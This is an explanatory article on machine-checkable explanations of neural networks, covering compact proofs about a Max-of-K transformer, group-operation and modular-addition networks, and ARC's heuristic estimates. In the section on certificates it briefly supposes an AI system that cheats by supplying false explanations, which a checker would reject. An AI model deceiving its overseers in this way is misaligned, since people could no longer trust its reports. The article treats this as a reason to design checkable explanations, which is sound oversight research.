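# Machine-checkable explanations of neural networks that may be as large as the network

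## Explanations written for a machine to read

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them little by little over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The resulting program usually works without anyone being able to say how. Most attempts to explain such programs aim for something a person can read, such as a diagram or a few paragraphs about what each part does. Some researchers aim instead for explanations that a computer can read, such as a formal proof or a large file of facts that a second program uses to predict the network's average behaviour. Such an explanation may be as large as the network. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others write formal proofs about small networks, while the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit,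 works on estimates that fall short of proof.

A weather forecast comes from an algorithm run on sensor data, and nobody can follow the computation step by step. *Explanation* (2023), a paper on the logic of explaining, defines explanations so broadly that the algorithm and its data together still count as an explanation of the forecast. The paper calls this result the weather forecast paradox.

### Weights, inputs and reverse-engineering

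A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. Most of them are weights, multipliers that set how strongly one step of the computation affects the next, and people in the field often use the two words interchangeably. An input is what the user gives the network, such as an image, a sentence or a row of numbers. The network multiplies the input by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sums and repeats this over several layers. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on any input and look at every intermediate number, but this arithmetic doesn't explain why the answers come out right.

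A claim such as "this network is right 99% of the time" also needs a statement of which inputs it covers. An input distribution gives each possible input a probability, and the accuracy is an average over that distribution. A network that reads handwritten digits might do very well on clean scans and badly on phone photographs, so its accuracy depends on the distribution. Researchers often make every input equally likely for toy problems, but nobody can write down the exact distribution of what people will type to a chatbot.

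*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as a set of techniques for reverse-engineering a network's weights into human-interpretable algorithms. Work in this field rests on the idea that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain what the network does, an assumption that *Paper Spotlight* (2025) quotes from Maxime Méloux and his co-authors.

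### The irreducibility objection

The irreducibility objection is that a trained network may have no faithful explanation shorter than the network itself. Any explanation short enough for a person to understand would then leave out part of what the network does.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, probably can't be distilled into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If it could, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which account for much of a network's complexity and are often the risky ones. As evidence, the commentary cites a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months examining how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performs a single task.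 They found a group of components that seemed to do the task, but the components did worse when its format changed slightly.

Several papers prove formal versions of the objection. They measure size by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour, which may be less than the size of the weights file. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model, in this sense, must differ from the model on at least one input. If it matched the model on every input, it would be a program for the model shorter than the shortest one, which is a contradiction.

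In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) show that the length of a completely faithful explanation plus the average surprise of the AI's predictions cannot fall below a measure of the environment's complexity, up to small terms. Average surprise is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard score for language models. In a complex environment, an AI therefore either predicts poorly or has no short and fully faithful explanation. They study length because readability is hard to define, and an explanation has to be short before a person can read it.

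Their theorem concerns explanations for people. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* comes closer to explanations for machines. It treats an explanation as a complete package that takes inputs, produces outputs and can be checked without the original model. Anyone could turn an exact package into a program that reproduces the behaviour, so the package cannot be much smaller than the shortest such program.

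### Three sizes

Calling an explanation "short" means little without a comparison, and discussions of the objection can switch between three quantities: how much a person can read, how many bits the weights contain, and how many different inputs the network could receive. To see how much these differ, suppose a language model has one billion weights of 16 bits each and reads passages of exactly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000.

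A person can read a 100,000-word book, which holds about 5 million bits as plain text, but few readers could keep all of it in mind at once. The model's weights come to 16 billion bits, or more than three thousand such books. Someone who read out one weight per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years, and would still not understand how the model works.

There are 50,000<sup>1,000</sup> possible inputs, or about 10<sup>4,699</sup>. A computer that had tried a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10<sup>36</sup>. Faster hardware does not make it practical to try them all, whereas 16 billion bits fit on a cheap memory stick.

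An explanation as large as the weights is useless to a human reader, but it is still far smaller than a record of what the model does on every input. The record is larger even for tiny networks. The network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely picks the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. It has 8,320 weights and about 16.8 million possible inputs, which a computer can run through in about a minute. With twenty numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10<sup>36</sup> possible inputs.

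The two research groups measure the size of an explanation against different quantities. Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that his proofs compress the record of running the network on every input, which differs from compressing the network. A rewritten network could be larger than the original and still make the record shorter, if each input took less work to run. ARC allows the explanation to grow at most in proportion to the weights.

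### Checking an explanation and using one

A certificate is a written object that lets a checking program confirm a stated property without repeating the search that produced the certificate. For example, finding a train route from Lisbon to Warsaw of under three days may take a whole evening, but anyone with the timetables can check the written itinerary in minutes. The itinerary is a certificate that the trip can be made in that time. Similarly, Gross calls a proof compact if it is quick to check, not counting the time spent studying the network to find it.

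The checker is the program that reads a certificate and accepts or rejects it, regardless of how the certificate was produced. A ticket gate at a station similarly reads the code on a ticket and opens only if the code is valid.

A proof method is sound if it never accepts a false statement, even if it rejects many true ones. Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve. For example, a method that only ever concluded "this network is right at least 0% of the time" would be sound. The hard part is proving a lower bound high enough to be useful.

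A conclusion is defeasible if it is reasonable given the structure noticed so far but may change when someone points out more. For example, it is reasonable to conclude on a Tuesday morning that the post office is open. A reminder that today is a public holiday overturns the conclusion, even though the reasoning was sound. ARC's 2024 post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of how often the digit 0 occurs in the decimal expansion of π. The post treats a proof as out of reach. If one regards the digits as random, the best guess is one in ten, and it stands until somebody finds a pattern in the digits that changes it.

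Certificates and defeasible estimates can both start from a large, unreadable explanation, but a program uses it differently in each case. For certificates, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. Gross and colleagues give a mathematical argument that this result is a true lower bound for any weights. If their understanding of the network is mistaken, the bound will be weak but still true.

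*Competing with sampling*, a November 2025 post from ARC, describes a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, which ARC also calls advice, and returns its best estimate of the network's average output. The program isn't required to check the advice, so a false claim in it could make the estimate wrong with no warning.

ARC accepts this for two reasons. First, in the version of the plan meant for real networks, a second procedure builds the advice while training runs, and ARC wants a guarantee that the resulting estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training. That guarantee would hold whether or not the estimating program could verify any particular piece of advice. Second, some true facts have no short verification. If training tried many candidate networks and kept an extremely lucky one, an observer of the training could report the fluke but could not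 give a short proof of it. ARC estimates that checkable advice would require multiplying the allowed running time by the size of the weights, a factor in the billions for the invented model above, and does not expect that to be feasible.

A certificate can come from an untrusted source, even an AI system suspected of cheating, because the checker will reject a bad one. If a program can use advice but not check it, anyone relying on the result has to trust the process that produced the advice.

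### The two research groups

Gross came to neural networks from software verification. During his doctorate he was on the team that verified encryption code used for HTTPS, the protocol behind secure web pages, and he is one of the developers of Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. He and Agrawal founded Theorem, a San Francisco research lab for AI and programming languages. Y Combinator's *Jobs at Theorem* gives the founding year as 2025.

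Gross told Filan that their work on networks began as an attempt to prove things about them and gradually became a way of measuring how good an interpretation is. He gave two reasons for wanting proofs. The first is to cover the rare inputs that random testing would miss. The second concerns future AI systems that interpret networks automatically. It is hard to tell how far to trust a label that such a system attaches to part of a network. If the system has to deliver a proof, its users can grade the work by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound, and neither is easy to fake. People still do much of the interpreting in this research, since in practice they have to understand something about a network before they can find a short proof about it.

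ARC, whose stated mission is to align future machine-learning systems with human interests, supported the work on proofs, but in its 2024 post it called provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including by accident, and ARC expects these allowances to make the guarantees too weak to be useful as networks grow. Instead of proving a result, ARC prefers to estimate it by assuming that no hidden structure exists, and to revise the estimate when someone points some out. Gross saw the same difficulty with proofs but was more hopeful, saying in March 2025 that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

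By November 2025, ARC no longer required that people be able to understand an explanation. *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation, written in some formal language, could be as large as the network and as hard for a person to understand. ARC says most interpretability research seeks a partial understanding for humans, while its own seeks a full understanding for an algorithm. ARC compares its approach with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, with suitable advice, an estimate deduced from the weights can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

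ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic, but has no formal definition of the word. A later overview by one of ARC's researchers gives a working rule that one should never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* said that explaining a network trained to minimise some error amounts to producing a mechanistic estimate of that error. The same post calls ARC's approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

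## A transformer that finds the largest number: proofs shorter than checking every input

A network that picks the largest of a few whole numbers has no practical use, since one line of ordinary code does the job. Gross and colleagues chose it as the simplest setting for testing whether one can prove something about a trained network with less work than running it on every input. At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, they showed that this is possible, though the proofs that took the least computation guarantee an accuracy far below the network's true accuracy.

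### The task and the network

The task is called Max-of-K, where K is how many numbers the input contains. Each number is between 0 and 63. In the main experiments K is 4, the longest sequence for which the team could feasibly run every input.

The network is a very small transformer, the design behind today's language models. It has only one attention step, whereas a language model stacks dozens of such layers with other processing in between. The network turns each number into a list of 32 values, called an embedding, and adds another 32 values that mark the number's position in the sequence. The attention step works from the last position. It scores every position, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of what the positions contribute. The conversion, called softmax, is exponential, so a modest lead in score becomes a large lead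 in share. The network then produces 64 output scores, one per possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest score.

Its 8,320 weights are a 64-by-32 embedding table, a 32-by-64 output table, four 32-by-32 matrices inside the attention step and 128 position values. The team trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible. Training took under an hour on one processor. On average, the networks give the right answer for 99.92% of all possible inputs. The team also tested its proofs on 604 further networks, with K equal to 5, 10 or 20.

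Because there is only one attention step, the whole network comes apart into a few tables that anyone can compute from the weights alone:

- The attention table gives the score that each possible last number assigns to each number in the sequence.
- The copying table gives the effect of each attended number on each of the 64 answers.
- The direct table gives the effect that the last number has on the answers without passing through attention.
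- Two small tables hold the effects of position.

In the tables, attention scores rise with the size of the number and barely depend on which number comes last. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the copying table, every number above about 6 mainly raises the score for itself as the answer. The network therefore attends to the largest number and copies it. In the sequence 12, 50, 7, 33, the number 50 gets over a billion times as much attention as 33, so the output comes almost entirely from 50. Position and the direct route matter little. When the team deleted the position part of the attention scores, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

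### A proof as a computation

Each proof in the paper pairs a program, C, which computes the guaranteed accuracy from a network's weights, with a mathematical argument for one inequality:

C(M) ≤ average of f(M, t) over all inputs t, for every network M

Here f is 1 if network M gives the right answer on input t and 0 if it doesn't. The argument covers every network of this shape, so people need to write it only once. The full proof for a particular network is the argument plus a record of running C on its weights. The record makes up nearly all of the length, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much computation C takes. They give this as a formula in the network's dimensions and as a count of arithmetic operations. They measure tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy.

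The inequality has to hold for any weights, so C must use the worst case for any part of the network it doesn't compute.

Proofs that involve no understanding of the network set the baseline. A program can guarantee an accuracy of at least 0% without running the network, or find the exact accuracy by running it on every input. Gross told Filan that one can also run the network on half the inputs, count the other half as wrong, and guarantee up to 50%. A proof is interesting only if it guarantees a higher accuracy than this baseline for the same amount of computation.

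These proofs are not quite complete certificates. The team wrote the argument on paper, not in a language that a proof checker can read. The argument also treats the weights as exact real numbers, whereas computers round, and the team leaves the rounding error to future work.

### The brute-force proof

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64<sup>4</sup> sequences and counts the right answers. If v is the number of possible values (64), k the sequence length (4) and d the embedding width (32), there are v<sup>k</sup> sequences and each takes work proportional to v·k·d, so the total work grows as v<sup>k+1</sup>·k·d. The paper estimates about 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. The proof requires no assumptions about how the weights work, and its bound is perfectly tight because it equals the true accuracy.

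### The cubic proof

A shorter proof has to deal with many inputs at once. The cubic proof groups inputs by their largest number and their last number. Any other numbers are distractors, such as 12 and 7 in the sequence 12, 50, 7, 33.

Suppose we change the 7 to a second 12, or the 12 to a second 7. Gross and colleagues prove that one of these changes always leaves the network at least as close to a given wrong answer as before. This follows from the way attention averages its inputs. The worst case is therefore a sequence whose distractors are all equal. So if the network is right with two 12s and with two 7s, it must also be right with one of each.

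This replaces the task's 16.8 million inputs with about 179,000 cases to check. For example, for sequences in which the largest number is 50, the last number is 33 and there are two distractors, the program tries each value from 0 to 49 as the value of both distractors. If all 50 values pass, it can count every such sequence as correct. There are 50 × 50 choices of distractors and three places to put the number 50, so 50 checks cover 7,500 sequences. If two of the values fail, the program counts only the sequences that avoid both, which leaves 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912.

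The number of operations grows as v³k², hence the proof's name. The paper puts it at about 34 million, roughly four million times fewer than brute force needs. The guaranteed accuracy, averaged over the 151 networks, is 95.3%. Running the network for the same 34 million operations would cover fewer than one in a thousand of the inputs, so it could not guarantee 0.1% accuracy.

The missing 4.6 percentage points come from worst-case assumptions. The proof doesn't track each distractor's position, so it assumes the least favourable order and the most harmful effect of position. It also adds up the harm from different parts of the sequence even when they favour different wrong answers, although a real mistake requires a single wrong answer to beat the right one. And if one value fails as a distractor, the proof doesn't certify any sequence in its group that contains that value, including those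 the network gets right.

The proof identifies which groups of sequences it covers, and the network is right on every sequence in those groups. A user who cares more about some inputs than others can therefore reweight the groups to get a new bound without a new proof, although the bound may be poor if the important inputs fall in groups that the proof handles badly.

### Below cubic cost

The sub-cubic proofs can check pairs of numbers but not every combination of three. So for a given largest number, they treat all distractors below some cutoff as a single group instead of checking them one value at a time. They combine the most attention that any member of the group could draw with the most harmful effect that any member could have on the answer, even if no single number has both.

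The cutoff excludes distractors close to the maximum because they draw too much attention for such a crude treatment to work. If the maximum is 50 and the required gap is 3, the proof covers distractors up to 47 and counts any sequence that contains 48 or 49 as an error. The gaps are mostly between 1 and 5. On the network the team studied most closely, the proof counts about 6.9% of all sequences as errors because of these gaps.

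A simple search for the best gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof. The proof that uses these gaps contains only the table of gaps and a check that each one works, so the search doesn't count towards its length.

The sub-cubic proofs also take separate worst cases for parts of the network that the cubic proof considers together, which can greatly lower the accuracy they guarantee. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score when the maximum is even and subtracts 5 when it is odd, while another part does the opposite. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate worst cases gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking any worst case, so the two effects in the example cancel. The basic sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% accuracy with this trick and 34.9% without it, for about the same number of operations.

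Most of the remaining computation goes into multiplying matrices to produce the 64-by-64 tables. The attention table allows a shortcut because it is very nearly rank one, which means that each entry is close to the product of two values, one from a list of 64 for the last number and one from a list of 64 for the number that receives attention. In the closely studied network, this main pattern has a strength (singular value) of about 7,440, and the next strongest has less than 15. A proof can work with the two lists and bound everything else. The direct table allows a similar shortcut, but the team did not find one for the copying table.

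The team wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The table shows five of them for K = 4, where the networks' true accuracy is 99.92%.

| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v<sup>k+1</sup>kd | 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³k² | 3.4 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2.1 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 70.2% |
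| Sub-cubic, rank-one shortcut for attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 4.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2.1 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 31.6% |

The last two rows save nothing on a network this small, but they show what happens to the guarantee when a proof avoids multiplying out the attention table, which would matter more in a bigger network.

### Inputs multiply while weights add up

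Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64 but adds only 32 weights, for the embedding of one more position. The next table covers the same design up to K = 20. The weight counts assume that the width stays at 32, and for K above 4 the true accuracy is estimated from samples.

| K | Possible inputs | Weights | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic guarantee | True accuracy |
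|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 8,320 | 1.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 3.4 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 95.3% | 99.92% |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 8,352 | 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 6.7 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 94.1% | 99.90% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 8,512 | 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 91.4% | 99.88% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10<sup>36</sup> | 8,832 | 3.6 × 10<sup>44</sup> | 5.4 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 88.4% | 99.5% |

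From K = 4 to K = 20, the number of weights grows by 6%, while the number of possible inputs grows by a factor of about 10<sup>29</sup>. Checking every input at K = 20 would take about 10<sup>21</sup> times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whereas the cubic proof took less than two minutes.

Grouping the distractors explains the difference. Take sequences of 20 numbers in which the maximum is 50 and appears once, and the last number is 33. There are 18 distractors, but the program still tries only the values from 0 to 49. If all 50 values pass, these checks cover about 7 × 10<sup>31</sup> sequences. The whole proof considers about 1.6 million cases.

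None of these proofs is shorter than the network. Even at K = 4, the cubic proof takes about 4,000 operations per weight, so a written record of it would be far larger than the weights file. An explanation can be thousands of times longer than the network it explains and still save almost all the work of running the network on every input. The irreducibility objection does not rule out explanations of this kind.

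The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees as the sequences get longer. The guarantee falls from 95.3% to 88.4% for the cubic proof and from 70.2% to 56.1% for the basic sub-cubic one, although the networks themselves remain almost perfect. A wider range of numbers also weakens the guarantee. With values from 0 to 127 and K = 10, the cubic proof guarantees 88.2%, compared with 91.4% for values up to 63.

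### Short proofs and understanding

Gross and colleagues asked whether a shorter proof requires a better understanding of the network. They count the numbers that a proof still has to look up because its account of the network doesn't predict them, and they treat a lower count as better understanding. The brute-force proof has to look up 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The cubic proof needs about 16,000, mainly the entries of the three large tables, and the sub-cubic proofs need between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs thus tend to leave less unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, which seems right, since they devised both the measure and all 102 strategies.

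Comparing networks gives more independent evidence. Some of the 151 attention tables are closer to rank one than others, so the simplified picture of attention fits some networks better. Among proofs of the same kind and length, a better fit goes with a tighter bound. The fit accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness in the family of proofs where this relationship is clearest, and for between 22% and 42% in the other settings, which have longer sequences or more values.

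Across all the strategies, the relation reverses, and proofs that use more understanding give worse bounds. These proofs are also shorter, so they leave out more detail, and understanding recovers only some of the accuracy lost.

The largest reduction in computation requires surprisingly little understanding of the network. Gross told Filan that to get from brute force to cubic complexity, it is enough to know that the network finds its answer by attending to a single number. The proof can treat everything else as error. Even the proofs that use the rank-one pattern don't require the fact that attention rises almost evenly with the size of the number, which a person describing the network would probably mention first.

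Writing a proof can also teach researchers something about the network. When the team replaced every row of the direct table with the average row, the bound barely changed, so the direct route must depend very little on the last number. The paper acknowledges, however, that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Every attempt to bound the copying table with less computation failed. The team attributes this partly to not fully understanding how the matrices behind the table produce the copying.

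### Structureless noise

The sharp drop seen in the proofs that take the least computation comes from parts of the network that do nothing useful. The attention table is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest one or two patterns from each matrix. The remaining entries, which they call structureless noise, looked like random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

The noise is harmless in practice. If one multiplies the four remainders together, no two entries in the same row of the result differ by more than about 1.85. On the same scale, one step in the size of a number is worth about 7, so the noise can hardly change which number gets the most attention. But this multiplication is the very cost that the shortcut was meant to avoid, and the cheaper ways of bounding the noise give much larger figures:

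| How the proof bounds the noise | Largest possible difference | Equivalent steps in number size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Bound the matrices one after another | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply their overall sizes (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 97, the proof can confirm that the maximum gets more attention than a distractor only if the two are at least about 14 apart. This is why the guarantee falls from 67.5% to 31.6% in the last two rows of the earlier table of proofs. With a bound of 2,732, the proof could not confirm this for any pair, because the numbers only go up to 63.

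A simplified example shows why the worst-case bound is so far from the actual value. In a product of four 32-by-32 matrices filled at random with +1 and −1, each entry is a sum of 32,768 terms. The signs mostly cancel, so a typical entry has a magnitude of around 181. A proof that examines the matrices one at a time can't rule out that all the signs agree, so it has to allow for 32,768. Each further matrix in the chain multiplies the gap by between five and six.

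The noise isn't perfectly random either. When Gross and colleagues replaced the remainders with random numbers of the same spread, the largest difference averaged about 1.31. The actual figure of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so some structure must remain. They suspect that training allowed more noise for large numbers because a large maximum is usually further from the next-largest number. Still, assuming pure chance gives an estimate within a third of the true value, while the low-compute proof overestimates it fifty-fold. That is a strong argument for estimating the effect of noise when a proof isn't necessary, and Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with typical-case ones.

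For this network, anyone can multiply the matrices together. Gross agreed with Filan that this wouldn't take too much computation in large networks either. But when non-linear steps, such as setting all negative values to zero, come between the matrices, there is no single product to compute. A proof then has to consider all the ways the noise might affect these steps, which can take as much computation as running every input.

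Gross and colleagues therefore see noise as a key obstacle to compact proofs about larger models. They speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, the irreducibility objection holds for the noise even when people fully understand the useful part of the network.

### Work since 2024

The paper left open whether its approach would work for larger models or for networks with non-linear layers. Members of the team took up the question of non-linear layers with proofs about networks that do modular addition and networks that multiply elements of finite groups. In March 2025, Gross told Filan that the laborious methods for bounding errors had carried over unchanged to both tasks, though he had feared they were specific to Max-of-K. In 2025, *Evaluating Explanations* presented compact proofs as a general way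 to grade explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with the noise through further training of the network, sampling, or heuristic arguments of the kind ARC studies. Other researchers have since used heuristic arguments to estimate this same transformer's accuracy, without proving a bound. In March 2025, Gross was advising projects that aimed to suppress noise through further training until a proof became possible. He expected this to work only for noise that serves no purpose anywhere in the network. Some of what looks like noise in one calculation is useful in another, so training can't simply remove it. For such cases, he hoped to rearrange the network so that its parts avoid interfering with each other by design instead of by luck.

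Gross had also started a project on small language models, using a crosscoder, a tool that re-expresses a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a large collection. A proof could then check how pairs of features interact instead of running the network on every text. He expected the resulting guarantees to be empty unless there were nearly as many features as texts. He planned instead to use the unfinished proofs to find the features whose interactions would add the most error and which therefore most need explaining.

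## Modular addition and finite groups: proofs as a test of an interpretation

Nobody disputes how the Max-of-K network finds the largest number, but researchers have disagreed about other small networks. Compact proofs give them a way to compare their explanations. Gross told Filan that one can base proofs on completely different but equally detailed explanations of a network and see which does better. In their work on finite groups and modular addition, he and his co-authors found that earlier explanations had left an important part of the network unexplained.

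### Two explanations of the same networks

There are six ways to rearrange three cards in a row, counting the one that leaves them alone. Doing one rearrangement after another always amounts to one of the same six, and each of them can be undone by one of the six. Mathematicians call such a collection, together with its rule for combining two members, a group. (The rule must also be associative, which means that brackets don't matter.)

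*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five cards. The networks receive two rearrangements, x and y, and have to pick the rearrangement that results from combining them, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Each network has a single layer of 128 neurons. A neuron looks up one number for x and one for y, adds them and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. It then multiplies the result by a separate weight for each of the 120 possible answers and adds each product to that answer's score.

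Two papers had already explained such networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, relies on the fact that matrices can stand for group elements. The six rearrangements of three cards, for example, match the six ways to turn or flip an equilateral triangle so that it fits its own outline. A 2-by-2 matrix describes each movement, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined movement. Such a set of matrices is called a representation of the group. According to the paper, the network stores a matrix for each element, uses its ReLUs to multiply two of them and converts the product back into a group element. The paper did not explain how the ReLUs do the multiplication.

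*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Dashiell Stander and co-authors, instead explains the network through cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. A typical block in S5 contains the 24 rearrangements that move one particular card to one particular place. A neuron is inactive if the right answer is in its block. When it is active, it raises the scores of all the answers outside the block relative to those inside. Enough neurons together rule out every answer except the right one.

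### An explanation based on symmetry

Wu and colleagues found that both papers had correctly described individual neurons but lacked a precise picture of how the neurons work together. Their own explanation starts from sets of points that the matrices only move among themselves, such as the three corners of the triangle. They call these ρ-sets, after the usual symbol for a representation. One important ρ-set for S5 consists of the five corners of a four-dimensional counterpart of the triangle. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of corners, b and b′, and the neurons for all 25 pairs together give a possible answer z this score:

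score(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU[b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′]

Here ρ(x) is the matrix for x, and a is a direction that all these neurons share. Changing x or y only rearranges the corners. The sum includes every pair of corners, so it gives the same 120 scores, assigned to different answers. A network that followed this formula exactly would therefore score the correct answer above the wrong ones by the same margin on every input, and one run would be enough to measure that margin.

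This also explains why networks learn one of S5's two 4-by-4 matrix representations much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the representation they learn more often and ten for the other, so a complete set of neurons has 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

The certificate is a list of labels that assigns each neuron a representation, a ρ-set and a pair of points. A separate program finds the labels beforehand by fitting and clustering the weights. The checker confirms that the points form ρ-sets, builds an idealised network from the labels and runs it once to find its margin. For each input, the checker computes an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right on that input.

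The labels are at most a few thousand numbers, compared with about 46,000 weights. The checker still has to read all the weights to bound the difference between the two networks.

For a group with n elements and a network with m neurons, the work grows as m·n³ for brute force and as m·n² for the checker. These formulas differ by a factor of 120 for S5, but they ignore constant factors. When timed, the checker was about three times as fast, taking 0.75 seconds instead of 2.20. In 0.75 seconds, brute force could cover only about a third of the inputs, so it could guarantee at most 34% accuracy.

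Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. The checker's guaranteed lower bound on accuracy was at least 95% for 45 of them and 0% for roughly half, and it averaged 50.4% across all 100.

They also wrote a checker for the coset explanation, but it could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The idealised networks had a positive margin, but the limit on how much they differed from the real ones was far larger than that margin. The coset explanation specifies when a neuron's two input numbers should cancel out, but many choices of numbers satisfy this, and some would make a poor network. It constrains the output weights even less, so the checker has to assume the worst about both. It also leaves out a set of constants that the networks add to their scores, but the guarantee remained at 0% when the team trained further networks without them. They could not get a useful guarantee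 from the matrix explanation alone either.

These failures don't refute the earlier explanations. All 100 networks have the properties the two papers described. Wu and colleagues also had to turn someone else's informal explanation into a checker, and they acknowledge that their checker may be too pessimistic. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but they don't think a poor bound is strong evidence against one.

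### What the failed proofs revealed

Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks without a good guarantee didn't fit the proposed explanation. In some, the neurons did not share a single direction a. These networks tended to have larger errors and larger weights, as if training had got stuck at a poor solution. Other networks lacked neurons for some pairs of points, so the symmetry argument no longer worked. In all, 45 of the 100 networks had one of these problems. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

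The team found these gaps when it tried to prove bounds and failed. Checking only for the properties in the earlier papers would have missed them, since every network had those properties. The gaps were more common in other groups, affecting 48% of networks trained on the rearrangements of four cards and 78% of those trained on a 60-element group called A5. The method also gave no meaningful bound on the networks' loss, which measures how confident they are in the right answers as well as how often they are right.

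Researchers more often test an explanation by changing part of a network and observing the effect. Stander and his co-authors tested the coset explanation this way and got the results they expected. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that do addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the explanation can't be true there. Yet every change had the same kind of effect as before. For example, reversing the sign of one input's numbers reduced accuracy to 0% for both groups, while reversing both signs left it above 99%. These experiments could have counted against the coset explanation, but they support it only weakly.

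### A layer described by a table of its outputs

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 plus 30 makes 11. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer did this by placing the numbers on circles and adding their angles, a method now known as the "clock" algorithm. The same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a "pizza" algorithm in transformers with fixed attention. Such a network places the two numbers on a circle and takes the point halfway between them. This point lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite, so the network has to double its angle to get the angle of the sum. It then gives the highest score to the answer whose angle fits best. The network does this on several circles at once, and the numbers go round each circle at a different speed, or frequency.

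The doubling happens in the MLP layer, a block of neurons with ReLUs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies most closely a network in which this layer has 512 neurons and about 131,000 weights, more than half of the network's total. Zhong and colleagues had run the layer on every possible input and shown that it doubles angles, but had not explained how. Their claim is easy to understand, but the evidence for it was a table of the layer's outputs as large as the behaviour it was supposed to explain, so as a proof about this layer it saves nothing over brute force.

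Yip and colleagues replaced the table with an integral, which is the area under a curve. One can estimate such an area by adding up thin rectangles, and they found that each neuron acts as one rectangle. A neuron has its own angle φ, which fixes the rectangle's position. Its weights set the width, and its output for a given input sets the height. For each frequency k, the neurons together approximate the left side of this equation, with φ running over a full circle:

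∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right side is largest when c is the correct answer to a + b. The weights fit this interpretation well. Each neuron's output angle is almost exactly twice its input angle, as the formula requires. For one frequency, the input angles are about three degrees apart on average.

The curve's slope is never more than 2, so its height can't change much across a thin rectangle. Each rectangle's error therefore has a limit that depends only on the rectangle's position and width, not on a, b and c. Adding up these limits bounds the total error for every input.

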